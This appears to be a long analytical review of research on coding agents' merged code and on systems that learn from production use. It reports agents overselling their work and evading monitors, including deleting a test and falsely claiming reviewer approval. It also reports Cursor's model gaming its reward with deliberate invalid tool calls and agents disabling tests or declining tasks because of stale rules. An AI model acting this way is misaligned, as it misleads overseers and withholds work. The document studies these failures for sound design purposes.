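The experiment doesn't prove that untidy code caused the later failures. Later stages may be harder, and the agent also has to keep passing every earlier test. Researchers could separate these causes by letting some agents continue from a clean program at the same stage. If untidy code is a cause, even a small effect could change the choice between strategies. Strategy A's estimated pass rate is 7.7 percentage points above B's. Suppose each of A's minimal patches made every later change 0.1 points less likely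 to pass, and B's test-first changes did no such harm. Over 77 later changes, about eight working days at ten tasks a day, the harm from one patch would add up to 7.7 points and cancel A's lead on that patch. The agent's records would not show this, because each extra failure would count against the strategy in use when it happened.

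## What happens to agents' code after it is merged

A patch can pass every test when it ships and still make later work harder. Several studies from 2026 follow agents' merged code through the histories of public repositories, which show who changed each line and when. A learning agent could use these studies' measures as its late signal, but the measures differ in how closely they track harm and how easily the agent could influence them.

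### From passing tests to merging

Code affects production only after it is merged, and passing tests is often not enough to get it merged. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by five language models (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Most of these patches had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same benchmark issues, and they were not told which patches were written by people and which by models.

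The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of these patches left the bug in place or broke other code, and others ignored the project's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and on tasks of about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval, though METR calls these estimates less stable.

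Results were worse in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), where Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of issues, but none of the changes METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge. In both studies the agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after reviewers comment. The newest model in the larger study is also a year old.

Test scores rose faster than maintainers' approvals by 9.6 points a year, as would be expected if models were getting better at passing tests without getting better at the task. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is widening.

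A maintainer's decision is easy to learn from because it comes soon and concerns a single change. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent of the tests' errors. If a change has passed the tests and is 83% likely to be good, approval raises that probability to 94%. But maintainers decide before anyone has used the code, and their approval can be wrong, as it was when a colleague approved the Sydney patch.

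Merge rates on GitHub are harder to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. Its counts give merge rates of 83% for Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for Copilot, compared with 76% for humans. Codex's lead may come partly from how people use it. Developers typically read Codex's work before opening a pull request, so the worst attempts are never counted, whereas Copilot opens its own pull requests. An agent that learned from merge rates alone could treat this difference in workflow as a difference in quality.

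### How long merged lines last

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. It compared agents' lines with human lines in the same repository, following each line from its merge until someone changed it or 2025 ended. Every line was merged at least five months before the end of 2025.

Many lines were still unchanged at the end, so nobody knows how long they will last. Survival analysis deals with this by comparing hazards. The hazard at time $t$ is the rate at which lines that have lasted until then are changed, and the hazard ratio is

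$$\text{HR} = \frac{h_{\text{agent}}(t)}{h_{\text{human}}(t)}$$

If 1% of the remaining human lines change in some week and 0.83% of the remaining agent lines do, the hazard ratio for that week is 0.83. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. If the ratio stays constant, the shares of lines still unchanged are related by

$$S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{\text{HR}}$$

The study's main estimate was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. By the end, 34.5% of human lines had changed. Applying the main estimate to that share gives a prediction of about 30% for agents' lines, compared with the 28% that actually changed.

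This estimate weights every pull request equally. Weighting every line equally instead gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be in either direction. A few huge changes dominate the second calculation. For instance, one pull request supplied 42% of all Devin's lines. The ratio fell over time, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.65 after 90 days.

The survival of lines would be a poor late signal, because people change code for many reasons. Only 35.6% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' lines were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human lines. Survival also depends on which file the code is in. A file's size and recent history predicted later changes with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the words in its code. An agent rewarded for lines that last could put its code in files that nobody works on, or write more tests,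 which change less often than other code. Faulty lines can also survive because nobody has noticed the fault, as the lines behind the double charge in Sydney did for five weeks.

### Corrected more often

Counting only corrections comes closer to the goal. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, again comparing agents with humans in the same repository. The hazard ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45), which shows no clear difference. For corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), it was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12).

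The two results are consistent because corrections are a minority of changes. If corrections made up a tenth of all changes to human lines, a 49% increase in corrections would raise the total number of changes by only about 5%. The absolute difference is also modest, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days.

Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When agents' share of the code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar among commits made by humans alone. Agents' changes may make later work harder, but a project that adopts agents quickly may also be growing quickly and breaking more for that reason.

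In projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review, agents' lines were changed more often relative to human lines. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. However, the six project characteristics in this analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, so it is still mostly unknown why agents' code lasts in some repositories and not in others.

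### Reverts and confirmed fixes

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, including 3,035 written by humans, and looked for later commits whose messages described a revert (undoing a change). The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex (odds ratio against humans 0.50) and 14.5% for Devin (odds ratio 1.31). The other three agents did not differ clearly from humans.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' and humans' merged pull requests over the same period. They found a confirmed fix within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans', with an interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

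The table shows each agent's outcome measures side by side. All three studies use the AIDev collection, but each selects different repositories.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Hazard ratio for any change (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% | 0.69 |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% | 0.75 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% | 0.96 |
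| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% | Too few to tell |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% | Too few to tell |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. A loop would therefore favour Codex over Copilot if it learned from reverts, and the reverse if it learned from confirmed fixes.

Neither label is accurate enough to settle the question. Kraishan searched only the history of the file that each pull request changed most, and apparently did not check which change a revert had undone. In a frequently edited file, the revert may have undone someone else's change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' results suggest how much this could matter. They first collected later fixes that touched the same files, and found at least one for 22.9% of agents' pull requests. After people and a language model read each pull request and fix together, only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix for the change in question.

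The comparison between Codex and humans is also uneven. Codex's revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, but Kraishan's data contain only 9,750 pull requests, across all agents, from repositories that also have human ones. At least 45% of the Codex pull requests must therefore come from repositories with no human pull requests to compare them with. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev, so their fix rate would miss repairs that someone committed directly. These omissions may be more common for some agents than for others.

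A team can do better with its own records. A standard revert message names the commit it undoes, so the team can match the revert to the right change without guessing. Fixes need more care because agents wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to their own changes. If the team identifies fixes by their titles, an agent can lower its fix rate by calling a repair a clean-up, so somebody other than the agent should decide what counts as a fix.

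Churn, or how much people keep changing recent code, is even easier to game. Kraishan divides the number of later commits by the number of lines in the pull request. Claude Code did best by this measure, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. Two or three later commits to a pull request of either size would produce roughly these rates. An agent could therefore halve its churn by writing twice as many lines for the same job.

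### How much the verdict depends on the method

Each of these studies had to decide how to track a line of code, which files to include and what to count. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed their earlier data, varying nine such choices across 88 survival analyses. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, agents' lines almost always lasted longer, though the size of the difference varied.

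Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code depended on how the uncertainty was calculated. When comparisons across repositories treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines changed significantly sooner than human lines. Only three did when the calculation allowed for similarities between lines in the same repository, about as many as when the labels for who wrote each line were randomly shuffled. When code was compared only within repositories, no analysis found a difference.

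Lines are not independent because one commit can change thousands of them, for example when a team reformats its code. Suppose a repository contributes 3,000 lines, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1. The number of independent lines that would carry the same information is

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 + 2{,}999\times0.1} \approx 10$$

The same applies to an agent's own records. Ten faulty lines from one misunderstanding should count against its strategy once.

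Two other choices had large effects. Some programs follow a line by its number, which changes whenever someone inserts text above it. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, this method was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a modification, compared with 99% for a method that followed the line itself. The second choice is whether to include third-party and generated code, which projects replace in bulk. When every line had equal weight, including this code raised the share of changed human lines from 30% to 50%. Most of this code was in a single bundled file.

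Rahman and colleagues also reran five published study designs on their data and found that changing a single choice could change the result of each. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference in overall changes within repositories, but whether agents' code received more corrections depended on how they classified the commits. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72 for agreement with human labels and keyword rules scored 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. This combined classifier agreed well with one author's labels on 100 commits, but the ratio of 1.49 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

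A team should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results and keep the agent from changing the measure, because an agent that searched 88 analyses for results in its favor would probably find some.

### Reverts, fixes and incidents as labels

One fault can lead to a revert, a later fix and an incident, but any of these can also occur alone. If a merge breaks the build and an engineer reverts it ten minutes later, there is no incident, because no customer ran the code. The double charge in Sydney was an incident, but it would probably never lead to a revert, because undoing the patch would bring back the daytime renewals. Instead, the team would write a fix a few days after the incident. If the team only refunded the customers and adjusted a server setting, the repository would show neither a revert nor a fix.

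Reverts, fixes and incidents also come after different delays. People often revert a change as soon as they see a problem, but they may also do so months later because plans have changed. A fix can come only after someone has understood the fault. An incident happens only when something triggers it, such as a particular date, a sudden rise in traffic or an unusual customer. An agent that corrects its estimates for delay by giving young changes less weight therefore needs a separate schedule for each label. The timing that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found implies that a week-old change has had about half of its 30-day fixes, but it has perhaps had only a small part of its incidents.

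Treating the labels as the same can badly distort the value of a strategy. Suppose 4.5% of shipped changes need a later fix, but only one fix in ten follows an incident. If the agent counts every fix as an incident that cancels out ten good changes, it charges itself $0.045\times11$, or about 0.5 units per shipped change. Now suppose instead that an ordinary fix costs half as much as a good change is worth and the original change keeps its value. The expected loss is then

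$$0.0045\times11 + 0.0405\times0.5 \approx 0.07$$

The first calculation overstates the loss by a factor of seven, which could lead the agent to decline work it should do. Ignoring fixes would discard useful evidence, because fixes are more common than incidents and some of the same weaknesses in a strategy probably cause both. The agent can keep separate rates and losses for fixes and incidents.

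### What agents report about their own work

A learning loop also needs an accurate record of what the agent did, and the agent often writes that record. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model judged each session against written criteria for two kinds of behaviour.

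One was overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of integration tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. Examples include merging a change without authorisation and falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

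| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The often-quoted rate of about 2% describes only the public sessions. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. An agent that runs ten sessions a day would severely oversell its work about once every five or six working days at the public sessions' rate, and once in 100 working days at the other collection's rate. The users, tasks and models all differed between the collections, so the gap has no single obvious explanation. Zhang also warns against ranking models by these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

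These judgements are available as soon as a session ends, before production outcomes are known, so they cannot replace those outcomes. Until then, they can protect the evidence the agent learns from. In the session with the deleted test, the remaining tests could all pass, and a loop that relied on the agent's summary would record a success. The team should take results directly from the test runner and the review system, and count a run with a deleted test as a failure unless a person approved the deletion.

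### Authorship, assignment and missing incidents

Researchers usually identify an agent's work from account names, branch names or a line in a commit message, and these can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests credited to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 89% of them, and a human had made all the substantive changes in 6%. Of 200 pull requests credited to humans, they estimate that 5.5% contained visible but unrecorded AI work. If both kinds of error are random, they make a true difference between the groups look about 12% smaller. AI help that leaves no trace would make it look smaller still.

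These studies did not assign tasks at random. Developers choose what to give an agent, and they may keep difficult or risky work for themselves. The results also vary with the period studied. In *Will It Survive?*, the hazard ratio for Devin was 0.95 over the whole period but 0.61 among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, only 133 of which were Devin's. Review also removes some bad changes before the follow-up begins. If reviewers reject more than half of one agent's work and less than a fifth of another's, the agent with the weaker attempts may look just as good when only merged changes are compared.

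Almost all of this code is open source, often in popular projects. A fault in an open-source library may harm a company that uses it without ever appearing in the project's history. The studies of merged code count changed lines, reverts and fixes rather than production incidents, so their ratios can't be used as the incident rate for strategy A or B.

A company can measure its own agent's strategies more directly because it has both the code and the incident reports. It would need to store the agent's version, the strategy and a run ID with every commit. An engineer who traces an incident to a line of code could then use the repository's history to find the commit and the strategy recorded with it. The agent should not be able to edit those fields.

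## Reports from systems that learn from use in production

Several companies have built systems that feed evidence from real use back into an agent. The simplest keep a file of written rules, while the most ambitious update the model's parameters several times a day. Most published accounts come from the people who built the systems, and few include a comparison group.

### Review comments kept as rules

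*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team turned reviewers' comments into rules for its coding agents. Both authors work at Microsoft, and the code belonged to a platform of more than 35 services. When a reviewer corrects the agent's code, the engineer who receives the comment decides whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the engineer adds a rule to an instruction file that every agent session loads. The new rule needs a pull request, like any code change, and a script checks that the file is well formed.

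In one case, the agent added code that called another internal service but did not add the call to a security allowlist. A reviewer noticed. The file now has a rule that every such call needs an allowlist entry, with a reference to the review comment that led to it.

The number of these rules grew from 5 to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the team's own analysis, and three from production errors. The agent therefore learned something from production, but most of its rules came from gates.

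Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that none of nine corrected mistakes recurred in 74 exposures. They count every session after the team added a rule as an exposure for that rule, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to repeat the mistake. A rule added in the third of the 11 sessions therefore has eight exposures. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code, and an agent that spends a session investigating an incident is unlikely to have an opportunity to omit an allowlist entry.

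It is also unclear how often the mistakes would have come back without the rules. If each mistake occurred in one session in 50, all 74 exposures would pass without a mistake about 22% of the time even with no rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty say they had no control group and propose running one agent with the rules and one without on the same stream of tasks.

Two of the rules contradicted each other. One required the agent to dispose of every disposable object, and the other forbade this for objects managed by a shared factory. The team noticed the conflict during a code review and narrowed the first rule. A rule based on a single correction can easily be too broad, like the instruction in the Sphinx file to attribute every new test failure to the agent's own edits.

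The same pattern works for tasks other than writing code. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes an agent that labels new GitHub issues for the software company Warp. Maintainers comment on labels it missed, and an agent following a second set of instructions uses those comments to improve the labeling instructions. Anthropic sells the model, so this customer story is useful mainly as a description of the design.

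### When to retire a lesson

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty seldom remove a rule and list continuous growth among their design principles. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether old rules still had any effect in a personal repository of job applications, language notes and household paperwork. Three agent tools edited the repository every day under shared rules. They worked with files, commits and checks much as coding agents do, although the repository is not a software product.

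Over six weeks, the log reached 118 failures. Of these, 23 led to a written rule, 38 to a check or other code, and 57 only to a correction of the faulty document. Although the owner had to approve every change to a rule or check, the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up removed about a third of the text, but the rules then started growing again.

Failures of the same kind recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur after 8, while the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. These counts overstate how often fixes fail, because a recurrence is counted as soon as it happens, but a fix counts as successful only after at least seven days without one. The failure categories are also broad, so an outdated sentence in the documentation counts as a recurrence of a different one fixed earlier.

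The replays are more informative. For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, added only the fix to one, and gave an agent the original task three times in each copy. The agent used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is newer than some of the models that had made the mistakes.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
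|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation | Check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

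Three of the failures did not happen even without the fix, but only the case of the reversed decision suggests that a written rule may no longer be needed. In the cover-letter test, both copies still contained a written ban on the dash, which the agent may have been following. In the Git test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so there was nothing to block.

The last row shows a side effect of keeping rules. Another rule told the agent to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The old repository listed deadlines that looked close by the computer's current clock, so the agent declined the task in all six runs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the task but overestimated the time in two of three runs both with and without the rule being tested, so that rule may never have worked.

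Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends adding to each lesson the model version that made it necessary and a date for retesting it. After a model upgrade, the harness should replay the original task without the lesson and archive the lesson if the outcome is the same. This requires the team to keep the task and the state of the repository from the day of the failure.

Three runs are too few for such a decision. A mistake that happens in 63% of runs would still not appear in three runs about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%, the team needs 29 runs without the mistake. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so the team could afford 29 runs per lesson for short tasks like these.

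The team should also remove lessons one at a time. If two lessons prevent the same mistake, the mistake won't recur in a replay that leaves out only one of them, so each will look unnecessary. After archiving one, the team has to test the other again.

A clean replay is a poor reason to drop protection against rare and serious harm. Let $r_0$ be the chance of the harm per task without the rule, $r_1$ the chance with it, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of keeping the rule, including work it wrongly blocks. The rule is worth keeping if

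$$(r_0 - r_1)L > c$$

If an agent would wipe unsaved work once in 1,000 tasks, and each wipe would cancel out the value of 100 good changes, a block that always prevents this saves the equivalent of 0.1 good changes per task on average. That is a large benefit for a few lines of code, but 29 replays without the block would have a 97% chance of showing no wipes. The block in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository stopped harmless work at least twice because the work quoted a forbidden command, but it also stopped all four attempts in the session logs to overwrite shared history.

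*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) shows why keeping only the lessons an agent has learned most often can fail. The paper's system, which IBM uses in its products, has an agent write lessons from its own runs and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it. The results come from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, rather than from production.

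With DeepSeek-V3.2, 144 of the 191 guidelines had a support count of one, meaning that the agent had learned them only once. Using all 191 raised task completion by 9.5 percentage points, while using only the other 47 raised it by 5.9. Dropping the 144 learned only once would therefore have lost more than a third of the gain, or six tasks out of 168.

A popular guideline can also be wrong. One was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed everything after it. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the wording by hand. Their system cannot detect when a guideline has become outdated or harmful, and they say they would not run such a loop unattended without a signal for this.

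Their results support repeating the test after each change of model. A weaker model completed 51.2% of the tasks with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. The results also support repeating each run, because about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome between identical DeepSeek runs. An early version of their merging step silently deleted the support counts, so a team that stores a model version with each lesson should check that merging two lessons preserves it.

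### Turning incidents into gates

A written rule works only if the model follows it, whereas a check can block a change that breaks the rule. In the replays on Sonnet 5.5, a check before each commit was the only fix that visibly changed the result. Production incidents can lead to new checks for faults that the existing ones miss.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how much these misses matter when agents run across thousands of software components without direct supervision. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance, and one whose change fails the automatic checks wastes an engineer's time. Spotify considers the most serious failure to be a change that passes the checks but does the wrong thing. Reviewers struggle to spot such changes among thousands, and a merged one can break production.

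Spotify's agent can call a tool that builds and tests its change, but it has no information about which checks the tool runs. Once those checks pass, a language model compares the change with the original instructions. The model rejects the change in about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent did something outside its instructions, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. The agent corrects the problem in about half of those sessions, so roughly one session in eight ends with a rejected change.

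Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge. A judge that rejected a random quarter of sessions would have the same veto rate, so the rate doesn't measure its accuracy. To measure that, engineers would have to examine a sample of both approved and vetoed changes. The judge would not have stopped the Sydney patch, which did exactly what the engineer had asked. Its feedback also lasts only until the session ends, so it improves the current change but not the agent's later work.

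Bernstein's *Incident-to-eval synthesis* describes how the program, which coordinates coding agents, turns failures into test cases for later runs. Bernstein collects tasks that failed permanently, written analyses of its own failures, and merged pull requests in which two or more repair commits followed the original one. For each incident, it removes passwords and other secrets, extracts the smallest trigger it can find, and writes one test case with a severity and a reference to the incident. By default, it does this automatically whenever a task fails permanently. Later agents must pass the most severe cases before a release, while failures on the others only produce warnings.

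The documentation defines a measure of how often incidents recur but reports no values, so it is evidence that the design is workable but not that it helps. Bernstein's incidents are also mostly failures during development. An engineer would have to add the double charge in Sydney as a test, because customers noticed it weeks after the merge.

Such a test does help against Goodhart's law in one respect, because it brings in evidence from outside the gate, as the outer revision loop is meant to, and removes one known case of false acceptance.

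The agent is still selected for passing the gate, though, and the new test covers only the fault that someone found. A test for the night when 2:30 a.m. occurs twice in Sydney doesn't cover the October night when the clocks jump from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. and 2:30 never occurs. A program that passes the test might skip every renewal that night. Bernstein creates exactly one case per incident, so an engineer would have to write the October test by hand. It would be best to hide some of these additional tests from the agent, since it could otherwise write code that handles only the dates in the tests.

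The log of 118 failures shows the same limit. Each new check in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository stopped one form of outdated documentation, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. A recurrence rate can therefore fall to zero while the total number of incidents stays the same. If half of a program's incidents repeat an earlier fault, tests made from past incidents can prevent at most half of the total.

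Outdated tests also need to be removed. Bernstein keeps every case until a person deletes it. If a test forbids charging a customer twice in a month, it would start to reject correct changes once the company sold second subscriptions, and an agent selected using that test would learn to avoid the new feature.

### Training on what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains the agent's model on users' reactions instead of writing rules or tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current model, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if there is no significant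 regression.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. Real users are also hard to simulate, and Jackson and colleagues consider this the largest difference between training and use.

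Cursor compared versions of its Composer model by assigning users at random. With the new version, the measure of how often an agent's edit stayed in the code improved by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Random assignment strengthens the comparison, but Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, the training reward also uses signals such as kept edits and dissatisfied messages. The test therefore shows improvement on measures the model was trained to improve, which is weaker evidence than improvement on a separate measure.

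The model found two ways to game the reward. The first used invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so the model learned to make them on purpose when a task looked likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, in equal numbers, has a success rate of 55%. If it makes invalid calls on all the hard tasks, the remaining examples show 80% success, but its real success rate over all tasks drops to 40%. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

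The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Scoring an unsolved bug at zero is the same mistake. The share of responses with an edit fell until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when the agent doesn't help them, so each attempt works like a bug report. The argument is reasonable for faults that users notice quickly, though in both cases the company still had to change the reward. It doesn't apply to faults that nobody notices for weeks, because Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of an edit. The engineer in the Sydney example would have kept the patch without complaint, and the model would have received a good reward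 for it.

Adding late incidents to this loop would be difficult. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship 168 versions in the five weeks before the double charge. Jackson and colleagues prefer to train each version on its own sessions, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for a similar loop, which also calculates an immediate reward from whether the user accepted or rejected a suggestion.

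Factory, another company that sells a coding agent, changes the agent's code instead of its model. Factory's *Signals* (2026) describes a daily process in which a language model reads thousands of sessions for signs of friction, such as a user repeating a request in different words. The system also compares these signs with error logs and recent releases, and it opens a ticket when a pattern becomes common enough. The agent, Droid, then writes a fix and reviews its own pull request, and a person approves the merge.

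Factory reports that the loop resolves 73% of issues automatically, in under four hours on average. It doesn't define a resolved issue or say how many recurred. In another example, requests that users had to rephrase fell by 30% within 48 hours of a change, but without a comparison group, a different mix of users or tasks could explain some of the drop. Factory's sample daily report lists friction in 34 of 1,946 sessions and gives the rate as 27%, but 34 of 1,946 is 1.7%. The percentage may refer to a smaller batch, but an agent that used such a report to fix itself could badly misjudge which problems are common.

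Factory found that sessions in which the agent made an error and recovered scored higher for user delight than sessions with no errors, and concludes that users value resilience. Delight would be dangerous as a reward, because selecting versions of Droid by it could produce an agent that makes small mistakes and then repairs them impressively.

The AI Council conference abstract *Recursively Self-Improving Agents as Autonomous Software Engineering* says that Droid now ships fixes to its own code every day after they pass regression tests, but gives no figures. It also lists reducing human review work as one of the design questions, although in Factory's earlier account, the person who approves the merge is the only safeguard that does not depend on the agent or an automatic check.

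### Finding the cause before training

The most detailed report of an agent learning from use in production is about a customer-service agent, not a coding agent. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles complaints about food deliveries in seven regions for Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. The smaller model served some customers while GPT-5.4 served the rest, and Keeta used the smaller model's failures to train it.

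A separate, stronger model inspects the conversations continuously. It sees the messages, the agent's actions and the state of the order, but not which version of the agent handled the conversation or how earlier checks scored it. An independent review then has to confirm each suspected failure. Low satisfaction or a long conversation is not enough evidence, because the food may have been late.

Before any training, the system looks for the cause of a failure, which may be the model, the written policy, a tool, the inspection itself or the infrastructure. Where possible, it replays the conversation and changes one of these at a time. Only the model's failures lead to training, because training on the others might teach the model to work around a broken tool, for example. Engineers repair the rest. If the system can't isolate the cause, it marks the cause as unknown.

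Under this procedure, the double charge in Sydney would mainly lead to a repair of the test environment. The model would not change, but the incident would still count in the estimate for strategy B.

When the model causes a failure, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. Another model then writes the smallest correction that the agent could have made with what it knew at that point. For example, if the order system showed only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still cooking, the correction can remove the claim about cooking but cannot add facts that emerged later. The correction must pass an independent check before it is used for training.

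Training then uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only what the agent saw and writes a fresh reply. The teacher also sees the diagnosis and the correction, and it gives its own probabilities for each word of the student's reply. Let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for word $v$ and $q(v)$ the teacher's. At each position, training reduces

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)$$

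where $S$ contains the teacher's 32 likeliest words (strictly, tokens). Suppose only two words are possible, and one begins the false claim about cooking. If the student gives that word a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the loss is 0.70. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two copies agree and the loss is close to zero, so training mostly leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

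In this method, the current model writes a new reply to the old situation, so the method can use old failures without having the model copy old text. Each example keeps the company policy that applied at the time. A coding agent could do something similar five weeks after a merge if the team had saved the original task and the state of the repository.

A new version must pass several checks before release. It first handles 559 simulated cases, where a refund counts only if the agent really issued it in the simulated order system. The inspection process then looks for bad cases in those conversations. The combined score is

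$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{accuracy} + (100 - \text{bad-case rate})\right]$$

with both parts in percent, and it must be at least as high as the current version's. Part of the live traffic then goes to the new version for a comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve the promotion. The table shows the starting version and the results of five rounds of learning.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
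|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The final lead in satisfaction is not statistically significant, so the evidence supports the claim that the system equals GPT-5.4, but not that it is better. Satisfaction has improved by 6.3 points since V0, or about two standard errors judging by the reported significance tests. V1 had a better offline score than V0 but did worse with customers relative to GPT-5.4. Few customers leave ratings, so that could be chance, but it still shows why a live comparison is useful after an offline gate.

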